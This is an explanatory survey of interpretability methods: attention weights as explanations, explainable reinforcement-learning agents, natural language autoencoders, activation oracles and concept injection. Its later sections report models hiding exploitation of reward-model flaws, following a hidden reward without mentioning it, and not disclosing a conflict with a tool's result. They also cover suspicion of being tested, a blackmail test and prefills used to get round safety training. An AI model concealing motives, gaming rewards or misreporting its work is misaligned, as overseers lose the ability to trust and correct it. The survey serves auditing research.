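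Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the experiments with altered weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, so it might never produce the weights an experimenter inserts. The network reduces a whole review, which averages 179 words and punctuation marks in one of the datasets, to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

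In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention. On two news datasets, forcing a network to weigh all words equally barely reduced its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so such datasets cannot be used to settle whether attention explains anything. They also retrained networks from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between runs that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

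Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b).

Here ŷₐ and ŷ_b are the predictions of the new and original networks, and αₐ and α_b are their attention weights. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. KL measures how far apart the weights are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. The new networks matched the originals' F1 scores on all four remaining datasets while using substantially different attention weights.

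One test of whether the imitator's weights were as informative as the original weights used each set to guide a simpler network that processes each word by itself. On long film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The imitator's weights also did worse on two other datasets, but equally well on one about anaemia.

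The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that they identify what caused a particular prediction, and the successful imitators are evidence against that reading. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention, but do not undermine the use of attention to provide plausible explanations. They cite Mark Riedl, later one of HEX-RL's designers, for the view that a plausible story about an action can be valuable even if it does not accurately describe what produced the action. HEX-RL's explanations might meet that standard, but saying that a fact "most influenced" an action is a stronger claim.

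In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested influence more directly. In networks that classify reviews and questions, they deleted the item with the highest attention weight, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and compared the effect with that of deleting a random item. Deleting the top item usually changed the output probabilities more. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the final decision. In only about 8% to 12%, deleting the top item changed the decision and deleting the random item did not. This surprised them, because these networks typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. One likely reason the decision rarely changed is that several sentences contained the same clue.

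They also deleted items one at a time until the decision changed. Choosing items by gradient often took fewer deletions than choosing them by attention. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, although it did about as well as the gradient in networks that did not mix information between words.

Later work has not produced a general answer. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to make attention more faithful, including training it to concentrate on fewer words, and cites the objection that other measures of importance already suffice. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) studied whether attention helps people understand a model and concluded that it does not. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task. Results from text classifiers therefore cannot establish whether the facts HEX-RL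 names cause its actions.

### What HEX-RL's explanations leave out

HEX-RL mixes information too, because its graph attention network combines each fact with its neighbours before weighing it. The policy also has other sources of information. Putting together the equations from the previous section gives

vₜ = gₜ + Σᵢ αᵢ ⊙ oₜ,ᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ ⊙ g′ₜ,ⱼ.

The network chooses a command using three terms: the whole graph, the game text and the four sub-graphs. Its immediate explanation uses only the weights β from the sub-graph term. When the game describes a jewelled egg in a nest, those words also reach the policy directly through the text term, and the explanation leaves this route out. The agent with no graph earned about four-fifths of HEX-RL's average score, so the text alone is enough for much of the play.

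The method also always names a fact, even when the graph as a whole hardly affected the action, because one fact must have the highest weight. If the real reason was a purpose, such as exploring, no triple in the graph expresses it.

An explanation can repeat an error in the graph and still be faithful, if that error caused the action. For example, the agent may have opened a bottle because a triple wrongly recorded that it had one.

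### A deletion test

Removing a triple and running the policy again would test the claim about influence. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose the agent is in the tree and explains "take egg" with ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩. Its action probabilities might be:

| Graph | Take egg | Go down | Open egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Without the named triple | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
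| Without a random triple (average of many draws) | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Removing the named triple changes the probabilities by a total variation distance of ½(0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.40. Removing a random triple changes them by ½(0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.02. The named fact affected the probabilities far more than the random one did, which is consistent with the agent's explanation.

Other results would mean something different:

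| "Take egg" without the named triple | "Take egg" without a random triple | What this would show |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.68 | The agent did not need the named fact. Either it had no influence, or other information took its place. |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | Removing almost any fact disrupts the policy, so the named fact is not special. |
| 0.69 | 0.35 | Other facts mattered more than the one with the highest attention. |
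| 0.85 | 0.68 | The named fact made the action less likely. Attention weights cannot show this, because they are always positive. |

The result in the first row needs a further test, because the agent may have got the missing information from the game text. The experimenter could also remove every mention of the egg from the text. If the probability of "take egg" fell to 0.15 only when both the triple and these mentions were removed, either source alone would have been enough. If it stayed near 0.70 even with both removed, the choice would look more like a habit, as with the agent that climbs whenever it sees the word "tree".

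HEX-RL's graph mask limits the words the agent can use, so deleting the egg entirely would rule out "take egg" even if the network had used no facts about the egg. An experimenter could easily mistake this for evidence that those facts caused the action. To avoid this, the experimenter should keep "egg" in the list of allowed words and remove the triple only from the whole graph and the sub-graph that the network takes as input.

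The policy might also behave strangely just because a graph with a missing fact is unlike those it was trained on. Comparing the results with those of random deletions and repeating the test over many moves both help to detect this.

HEX-RL's longer explanations need a different test, because HEX-RL uses the usual order of steps to infer that one depends on another. In *library*, the agent opened the door to the rare books room and then went south. A program could return the game to the point before the agent opened the door, skip that command and try going south. If this failed, going south would depend on opening the door. That would be a fact about the game, and would not show that the agent opened the door in order to go through it.

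### Modelling what actions do

The same gap appears in the work that inspired HEX-RL's longer explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains an agent's actions using a causal model of their effects, called an *action influence model*. Each variable in the game has an equation for every action that can affect it. In a simplified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, for example, the number of military units depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains new units.

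People draw a diagram of which variables affect which, and the program learns the equations relating them from records of the agent's play. To explain an action, the program follows the diagram from the action to the rewards. To explain why the agent did *not* do something, it compares the actual situation with one in which the other action would have been best. In one example, the agent had one supply depot, and the best number according to the model was three. When asked why the agent did not build barracks, the program answered that a supply depot was more desirable because the agent needed more depots to reach its ultimate goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

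Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people, who watched the agent play and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. Each correct prediction earned two points, and "I don't know" earned one. The group given causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, compared with 8.97 for those given a simpler kind of explanation and 8.53 for those who only watched the video. The improvement was statistically significant but modest, since answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

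A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), identifies the main limitation, which is that the equations describe the environment and not the policy. They can therefore explain why an action is a good idea but not why the agent chose it. For a skilled agent, these reasons will often be the same. But a causal model could correctly represent that climbing leads to the egg, and this would be the wrong explanation for the agent that climbs every tree out of habit.

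*Distal Explanations* adds a decision tree, a series of simple tests that ends in an action, and trains it to copy the agent's choices. The explanation then uses conditions that appear in both the tree and the causal chain. This brings the explanation closer to the agent's policy, but the tree can make the same choices as the agent for different reasons. The program could read the agent's reasons directly only if the policy were itself a decision tree.

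### Explanations from behaviour alone

In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues also used a decision tree to copy an agent's choices, but had a language model write the explanations. The agents were a medic and an engineer in a simulated search for victims in 20 rooms. For each action, the program found the path through the tree that led to that action, turned the path into text and gave the text to the language model with a description of the task. The language model never saw the agent's network. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), they cautioned that the agent only "may" have used the rules in the tree.

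Forty people compared pairs of explanations, giving 1,106 answers. They preferred explanations based on the tree to those the language model wrote from a sample of the agent's states and actions. They showed no preference between the tree-based explanations and those by a human expert who knew exactly how the agent behaved. An explanation can therefore seem as helpful as an expert's even if it was written without access to the agent's internal workings.

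The tree still made the explanations more accurate. In some situations, an agent's move could mean either that it was exploring every room first or that it was helping victims and clearing rubble as soon as it found them. When the agent was in fact exploring, the language model identified its strategy 90% of the time with the tree and never without it. Without the tree, the model assumed that the agent would help immediately, and many participants assumed the same.

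People were also poor at noticing when an explanation was wrong. Half of the explanations based on samples of behaviour contained invented facts or faulty reasoning, but participants liked these no less than the others. The language model could also predict an agent's move correctly without understanding the reason for it. One agent followed a fixed route and ignored both victims and rubble. Using samples of its behaviour, the language model predicted its next move about 60% of the time but never correctly explained why.

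## How can a neural network's activations be translated into sentences?

Someone with access to a network's activations might find reasons for its behaviour that an outside observer would miss. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to give activations to a language model and have it describe them.

Researchers wanted sentences because an older method, the *logit lens*, produces only a list of words. It treats an activation from the middle of a language model as if it came from the last layer, where the model converts its activation into a score for every possible next word, and lists the words with high scores. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the list might include "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". But the list doesn't show what part "Texas" plays in reaching the answer.

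### Putting an activation into a prompt

SelfIE and Patchscopes, both from 2024, let a language model interpret its own activations without extra training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. The experimenter runs the model on some text and saves the activation of the last token (a word or part of a word) at one layer. They then give the model a new prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replace an activation in this second run with the saved one. The model then completes the sentence. A different model can also interpret the saved activation, but researchers must first fit an *affine map*, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, to convert one model's activations into the other's format.

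The answer depends on which layer of the reader receives the activation. In the usual Patchscopes evaluation, experimenters try every layer and count a success if any of the answers contains the right word. Scored this way, Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, named the right currency for a country 31% of the time. When Li and colleagues took the activation from one layer and inserted it at one layer, accuracy fell to about 10%. Someone who didn't already know the currency would struggle to pick the right answer from the 32 produced by trying every layer.

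### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Later methods train the reader, which requires activations whose content researchers already know. In LatentQA, a set of training examples, these activations come from conversations that begin with an instruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a user tells the model to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The reader receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and it learns to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

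An *activation oracle* is a lightly retrained copy of the target model that answers questions about activations in its prompt. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, sets out the mechanism. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the oracle's second layer a program changes the residual stream at that position from r to

r + ‖r‖ h/‖h‖.

Here h is the target's activation and ‖h‖ is its length as a vector. The formula gives the inserted vector the same length as the one already there, so neither overwhelms the other. Oracles train on LatentQA questions, yes-or-no questions, and predicting the words before or after the activation.

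An oracle lets researchers ask about what interests them, but the question can suggest an answer. If they ask whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle can guess "yes" from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence. They trained their own oracles and found that small changes in wording moved the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

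### Natural language autoencoders

An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks trained together. One turns an input into a code, and the other rebuilds the input from the code. In a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, the input is an activation and the code is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method at Anthropic in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. Researchers don't need to know what an activation contains to train an NLA, because a program can compare the rebuilt activation with the original.

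The method uses three copies of a language model. The target model stays fixed and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The *verbaliser* receives an activation, multiplied by a constant, in place of the embedding of an ordinary word in its prompt. The prompt instructs it to describe this vector in four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the verbaliser's description, and a learned affine map turns its last activation into an estimate of the original.

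Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

In this formula, z is an explanation that the verbaliser wrote for the activation h, AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, and E means the average over many activations and explanations. The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from always using h̄ as the estimate, whatever the explanation. If that error is 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Perfect reconstruction would give an FVE of 1.

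Training was unstable when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target. The verbaliser had never been given an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. They therefore trained both copies on summaries first, as a *warm start*. To make the summaries, they cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, while the reconstructor was trained to do the reverse. FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start.

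After the warm start, the verbaliser trains by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations for each activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions receive higher rewards. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser moves from the style it learned in the warm start. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size took many more steps than the last.

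The method takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so researchers can't practically translate the activations at every position of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Why good reconstruction does not ensure a true explanation

The loss compares two vectors, so it doesn't measure whether the explanation's claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the explanation to be readable either. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers' text became garbled while their FVE kept rising.

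Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction shows only that a text picks out the right activation. Their example is an explanation which claims that the activation occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might recover the activation from the mention of those words alone. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with one about guessing the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new wording happened to move the reconstructed vector.

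Denamganaï proves a more general version of this point. Suppose a verbaliser always writes "odd" for "even" and "even" for "odd", and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructions would be just as good as they would be without the swap, but a person reading the explanations would mistake odd for even and even for odd. Therefore, no reconstruction score can guarantee that a human reader will learn the truth.

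Denamganaï describes an experiment that suggests the problem also occurs in practice. Researchers gave one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B a normal warm start and another a warm start on implausible summaries. The two NLAs reached final FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the first NLA's figure from 21%. Both figures are very low, but Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and a much larger share of the claims made by Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 are true.

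Training might still favour true explanations indirectly. The verbaliser can write only a limited amount, and a description of what the model is computing may help the reconstructor more than a quotation of the same length from the text. Experiments are needed to test this.

### Testing explanations by changing the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA explanation mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

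To test this, they rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and subtracting one from the other gave a direction Δ. They then steered the model at the line break by changing its activation from h to

h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other results were less coherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

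The edit put the word "mouse" into the explanation, so the steering may have made that word more likely, whether or not it changed a plan. Another experiment reduces this worry. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The explanation was then edited to say "penalised" instead of "rewarded". This edit added no number to the explanation, but steering with the difference between the two versions made odd numbers much more common.

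Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but note that it would respond to steering in the same way if it represented the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

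### Reading what the model leaves out

NLAs are most useful when the model's output omits something. Before releasing Opus 4.6, researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA explanations, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

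The researchers checked this account with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool, and this feature outweighed one for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. This is reasonable, but the attribution graph supports only the part about the arithmetic.

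An explanation is harder to check when it concerns whether a model suspects a test, because there is less evidence to compare it with. In one evaluation of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of suspicion in the explanations for 16% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations, although Claude never wrote that it was being tested. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower such percentages, and steering the model towards awareness of testing raised them.

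Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The measure also misses cases. In a blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA explanations at neighbouring tokens contained no sign of this suspicion.

### Hidden codes and invented details

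A verbaliser and reconstructor that train together could develop a private code, hiding information in word choice or punctuation that people would overlook. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes should break a code that depends on exact wording or order, but FVE fell only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. Shortening an explanation to two or three sentences reduced FVE much more, as expected when information is removed.

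Denamganaï tested whether an NLA's explanations rely on private conventions by giving them to the reconstructor from another model's NLA, which had to use them to tell a true account of a conversation from altered copies. With explanations from Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did as well as the original one. With explanations from Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than the outside one, but the outside one gained more when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts. Some NLAs may therefore develop conventions that outside reconstructors miss, though neither test found an elaborate code.

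Invented details are a much bigger problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim in its explanations about the text. About 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people, places or works and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Many false claims were still related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

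A claim in an explanation was more likely to be true when it also appeared in the explanations for several of the preceding tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and give little weight to a detail that appears only once.

The reconstructor can also help a little in telling true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Deleting a false claim on the right subject also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. That would explain why the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

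All these figures are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. No comparable figures exist for claims about what the model was planning or believed, which people most want from an NLA.

### Is this introspection?

An NLA's verbaliser never receives the conversation, so its explanation depends on the activation by an internal route, as introspection requires. But the verbaliser is a separately trained copy of the target model, and the target model neither writes the explanation nor receives it, so the explanation isn't a self-report. Anthropic describes the method as training Claude "to explain its own activations" and turning its thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld worry that such language will lead regulators and the public to treat the explanations as testimony.

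SelfIE is a harder case, because the same unmodified model produces both the activation and the description. But an experimenter has to save the activation and insert it into a new prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model can consult its own states when it answers an ordinary question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbaliser builds on an ability the target already has, since models that haven't been trained to do so can sometimes name a concept that researchers inject into their activations. Their verbaliser wrote nonsense before the warm start, which suggests that this ability is limited, or at least doesn't extend to activations in that unfamiliar position.

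A deceptive model may lie when researchers ask it to introspect. The verbaliser, a separate model that puts activations into words, has less incentive to repeat the lie because it is rewarded for encoding the activation. It may also be less able to reason its way to new conclusions, because it gets a single activation and not the whole conversation.

Šekrst and Geld compare NLA explanations to human self-reports, which have a similar weakness. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people looked at photos of two faces and chose the more attractive one, and the researchers secretly handed some of them the other photo. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers knew the reasons were wrong because they had recorded the original choice. With an NLA, nobody has an equivalent record of what the model believed.

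### Do the descriptions add anything to the input text?

A description of an activation is of little use if it only repeats what the model has just read. Li and colleagues tested for this problem with questions about facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A LatentQA reader given Llama 3.1's activations answered 64% correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. Llama 3.1 also scored 64% when given only the input text and the question, so good results on these questions don't show that a method has found anything inside the model.

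They next tried to separate the information stored in the target from the information stored in the reader. They invented people, gave them favourite foods, drinks and games, and trained the target on their biographies. The target learned the facts, but neither Patchscopes nor the LatentQA reader recovered any of them from its activations. After they trained the LatentQA reader on the same invented world, it began to get answers right.

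The decisive test reversed this arrangement by pairing a reader that had information about these people with a target that had none. The reader still gave the "right" answers between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Since these facts can't have come from the target, the reader must have recognised the names and supplied them from its own memory.

These results are strong evidence against assuming that a reader's fluent answer shows what the target knows. However, Li and colleagues used models of about eight billion parameters and did not test oracles or NLAs. An NLA's verbaliser begins as a copy of the target, so the two start with the same knowledge. This makes a mismatch between their knowledge less likely, but also makes it harder to tell whether a fact came from the activation or from the verbaliser's memory.

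Anthropic's best evidence that NLAs reveal more than what is in the input comes from an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. An AI auditor tried to find this motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one. The NLA's output even named the fictitious Oxford study from which the model had learned about these flaws, although the study wasn't mentioned in the auditor's prompts.

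This shows that an NLA can reveal information that isn't in the conversation. It doesn't fully answer Li and colleagues' objection, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model and so had the same study in its weights. This may not matter to an auditor, since the activations and the verbaliser's weights can both reveal what the model learned.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) offer another reply in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, Qwen3-8B did better when it read NLA explanations of its activations than when it read the text. The activations apparently contained information that the model couldn't report when asked. But the information was also in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 found much more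 of it by reading the text directly.

Denamganaï asked whether explanations are precise enough to expose a false account. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true description and up to eight false versions that changed one or two facts. A judge then had to pick out the true one. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched the judge's performance with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% was a perfect result. With the NLA explanation, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it scored more than 90%.

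The transcript had an advantage in that test because it contained every relevant fact. Denamganaï therefore added a question the transcript couldn't settle: whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could partly detect the hint's influence in the activations, scoring 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions and 0.87 for Gemma-3-12B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But none of more than a thousand NLA explanations mentioned a hint, and a judge who read them did little better than the baseline.

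An activation oracle did no better on the hint questions, but Denamganaï only asked it to "Describe this text", and a direct question might have worked better. The NLA results also come from one token position, and an explanation at another position might have mentioned the hint. But the probe shows that the information was there, so the missing hint was at least partly a failure of the verbaliser.

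In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in ordinary conversations. In one, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code because the names of two parameters suggested a range. Renaming them cut the error from 26 in 30 attempts to 1 in 30. An AI agent had to predict the effects of edits like this one. Giving it oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features, did not improve on its predictions from the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but presented one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

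### Later versions

Several groups tried to fix these weaknesses in the second half of 2026. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions. They also added a short final stage of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training instead, the verbaliser avoided errors mainly by becoming vague. A substantially larger share of the improved NLA's claims about the text were true, and it did better on most of their tests, but not at detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer.

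Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training can make an NLA less useful. Every test score improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, explanations became worse at revealing the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbaliser replaces information an auditor would want with information that helps the reconstructor more.

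AVPO, the method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), first turns an activation into a general text without taking any question as input. Separating this step from answering should make it harder for a question to prompt an invented answer.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies NLAs to the difference between two activations. It compares ordinary models with versions trained to conceal a secret word. For most of the trained versions, the description of the difference revealed the word. Subtracting the ordinary model's activation removes much of what both models represent about the input, so the description is more likely to be about what training changed.

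## Can a language model notice and name a concept placed in its activations?

If a language model writes that it was thinking about the sea, its activations may have represented the sea, or it may only be imitating the way people talk about their thoughts. Asking it more questions can't settle which, because it can answer those by imitation too.

In *concept injection*, an experimenter chooses a concept in advance, adds its activation pattern to a model's activations, and asks the model what it notices. The experimenter therefore knows the right answer, and can repeat the trial without the injection to see whether the report changes. Lindsey first published the method in 2025, with four experiments on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1.

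### Building the concept and running a trial

Lindsey began with 50 words, including "dust", "poetry" and "bread". To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Much of this activation has nothing to do with bread, since it also reflects the wording of the request and the format of the chat. To remove that part, Lindsey subtracted the average activation for 100 other words:

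v = h(bread) − (1/100) Σ h(w)

Here h(bread) is the activation for "bread", and the sum runs over the other words w. During a trial, a program adds the vector to the model's activation h at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through each model. In Opus 4.1, injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model, at a strength of 2 or 4.

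The prompt describes the experimenter as a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so in half of the trials. The experimenter then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the reply. Control trials use the same prompt without an injection.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. To succeed, a reply must be coherent, report an injected thought, and name the concept or something close to it. The report must also come before the concept appears in the text, or together with it, because a steered model often ends up writing the injected word and could then infer from its own text that something is odd. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, began to describe its mental state, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported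 an injected thought. Sonnet 4 is instructed to count such replies as failures.

In one of Lindsey's examples, the concept was "all caps". Lindsey recorded Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt containing text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. Without the resulting vector, Opus 4.1 said it detected no injected thought. When Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations, its reply began, "I notice what appears to be an injected thought", and went on to connect the thought with loudness or shouting. Neither the conversation nor anything the model had already written gave a clue to the concept, so the information must have come from its activations.

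The model also described the thought as overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that such details may be invented, since the prompt encourages them and the experiment has no way to check them. The experiment can confirm only that the model noticed something and roughly identified the concept.

### How often the models succeeded

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of settings, so 20% is about ten successes. Choosing the best combination probably makes the figure a little too high. None of the production models, the versions Anthropic offered to users, reported a thought in 100 control trials. Guessing can't explain the successes, because a model would have to guess the right word as well as say "yes".

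The other Claude models did worse, and the more capable ones among them were not consistently better. Models that had only been pretrained, without the later training that turns them into assistants, often reported a placed concept when there was none. Their correct reports never outnumbered these false alarms.

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with 20 questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers. A steered model might also claim to detect a thought only because that was the easiest way to mention the injected word. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

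Most trials failed. Weak injections often went undetected. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought, then added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. With "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it instead of answering the question.

Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal". It noticed random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even though Lindsey had made them much larger than usual. It also noticed concept vectors with their signs reversed, which have no obvious meaning. The words it gave for random and reversed vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects that it made them up and, if so, a model can correctly report that something has changed but invent what it was.

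The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies gave any hint of the concept.

### Separating thoughts from text

The vectors came from the model's responses to written words, so an injection might make the model process "bread" as if the word were in its input. In the second experiment, Lindsey gave the models a sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking, and injected an unrelated concept while they processed it. One prompt asked the model what word it thought about as it read the sentence, and another asked it to repeat the sentence.

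Sonnet 4 matched each answer to the first prompt with the closest of ten words, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. The repetition had to contain the exact sentence. All the models passed both tests for the same sentence and concept well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. An injected concept therefore doesn't simply overwrite the text. Lindsey finds this unsurprising, because earlier research showed that the middle and late layers hold more abstract information than the words themselves. The result also depended on the wording of the prompt, and the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

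*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a harder version of this test for models that process images. The model has to report in a single reply what object it sees, whether it detects an injected thought, and what that thought is. When the image shows a laptop and the injected concept is an airplane, the model succeeds only if it reports the airplane as a thought and doesn't claim to see one.

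### Disowning a word

Some chatbots let users write the beginning of the assistant's reply. This text is called a *prefill*, and people sometimes use it to get around a model's safety training. Lindsey's third experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier activations to tell prefilled text from its own.

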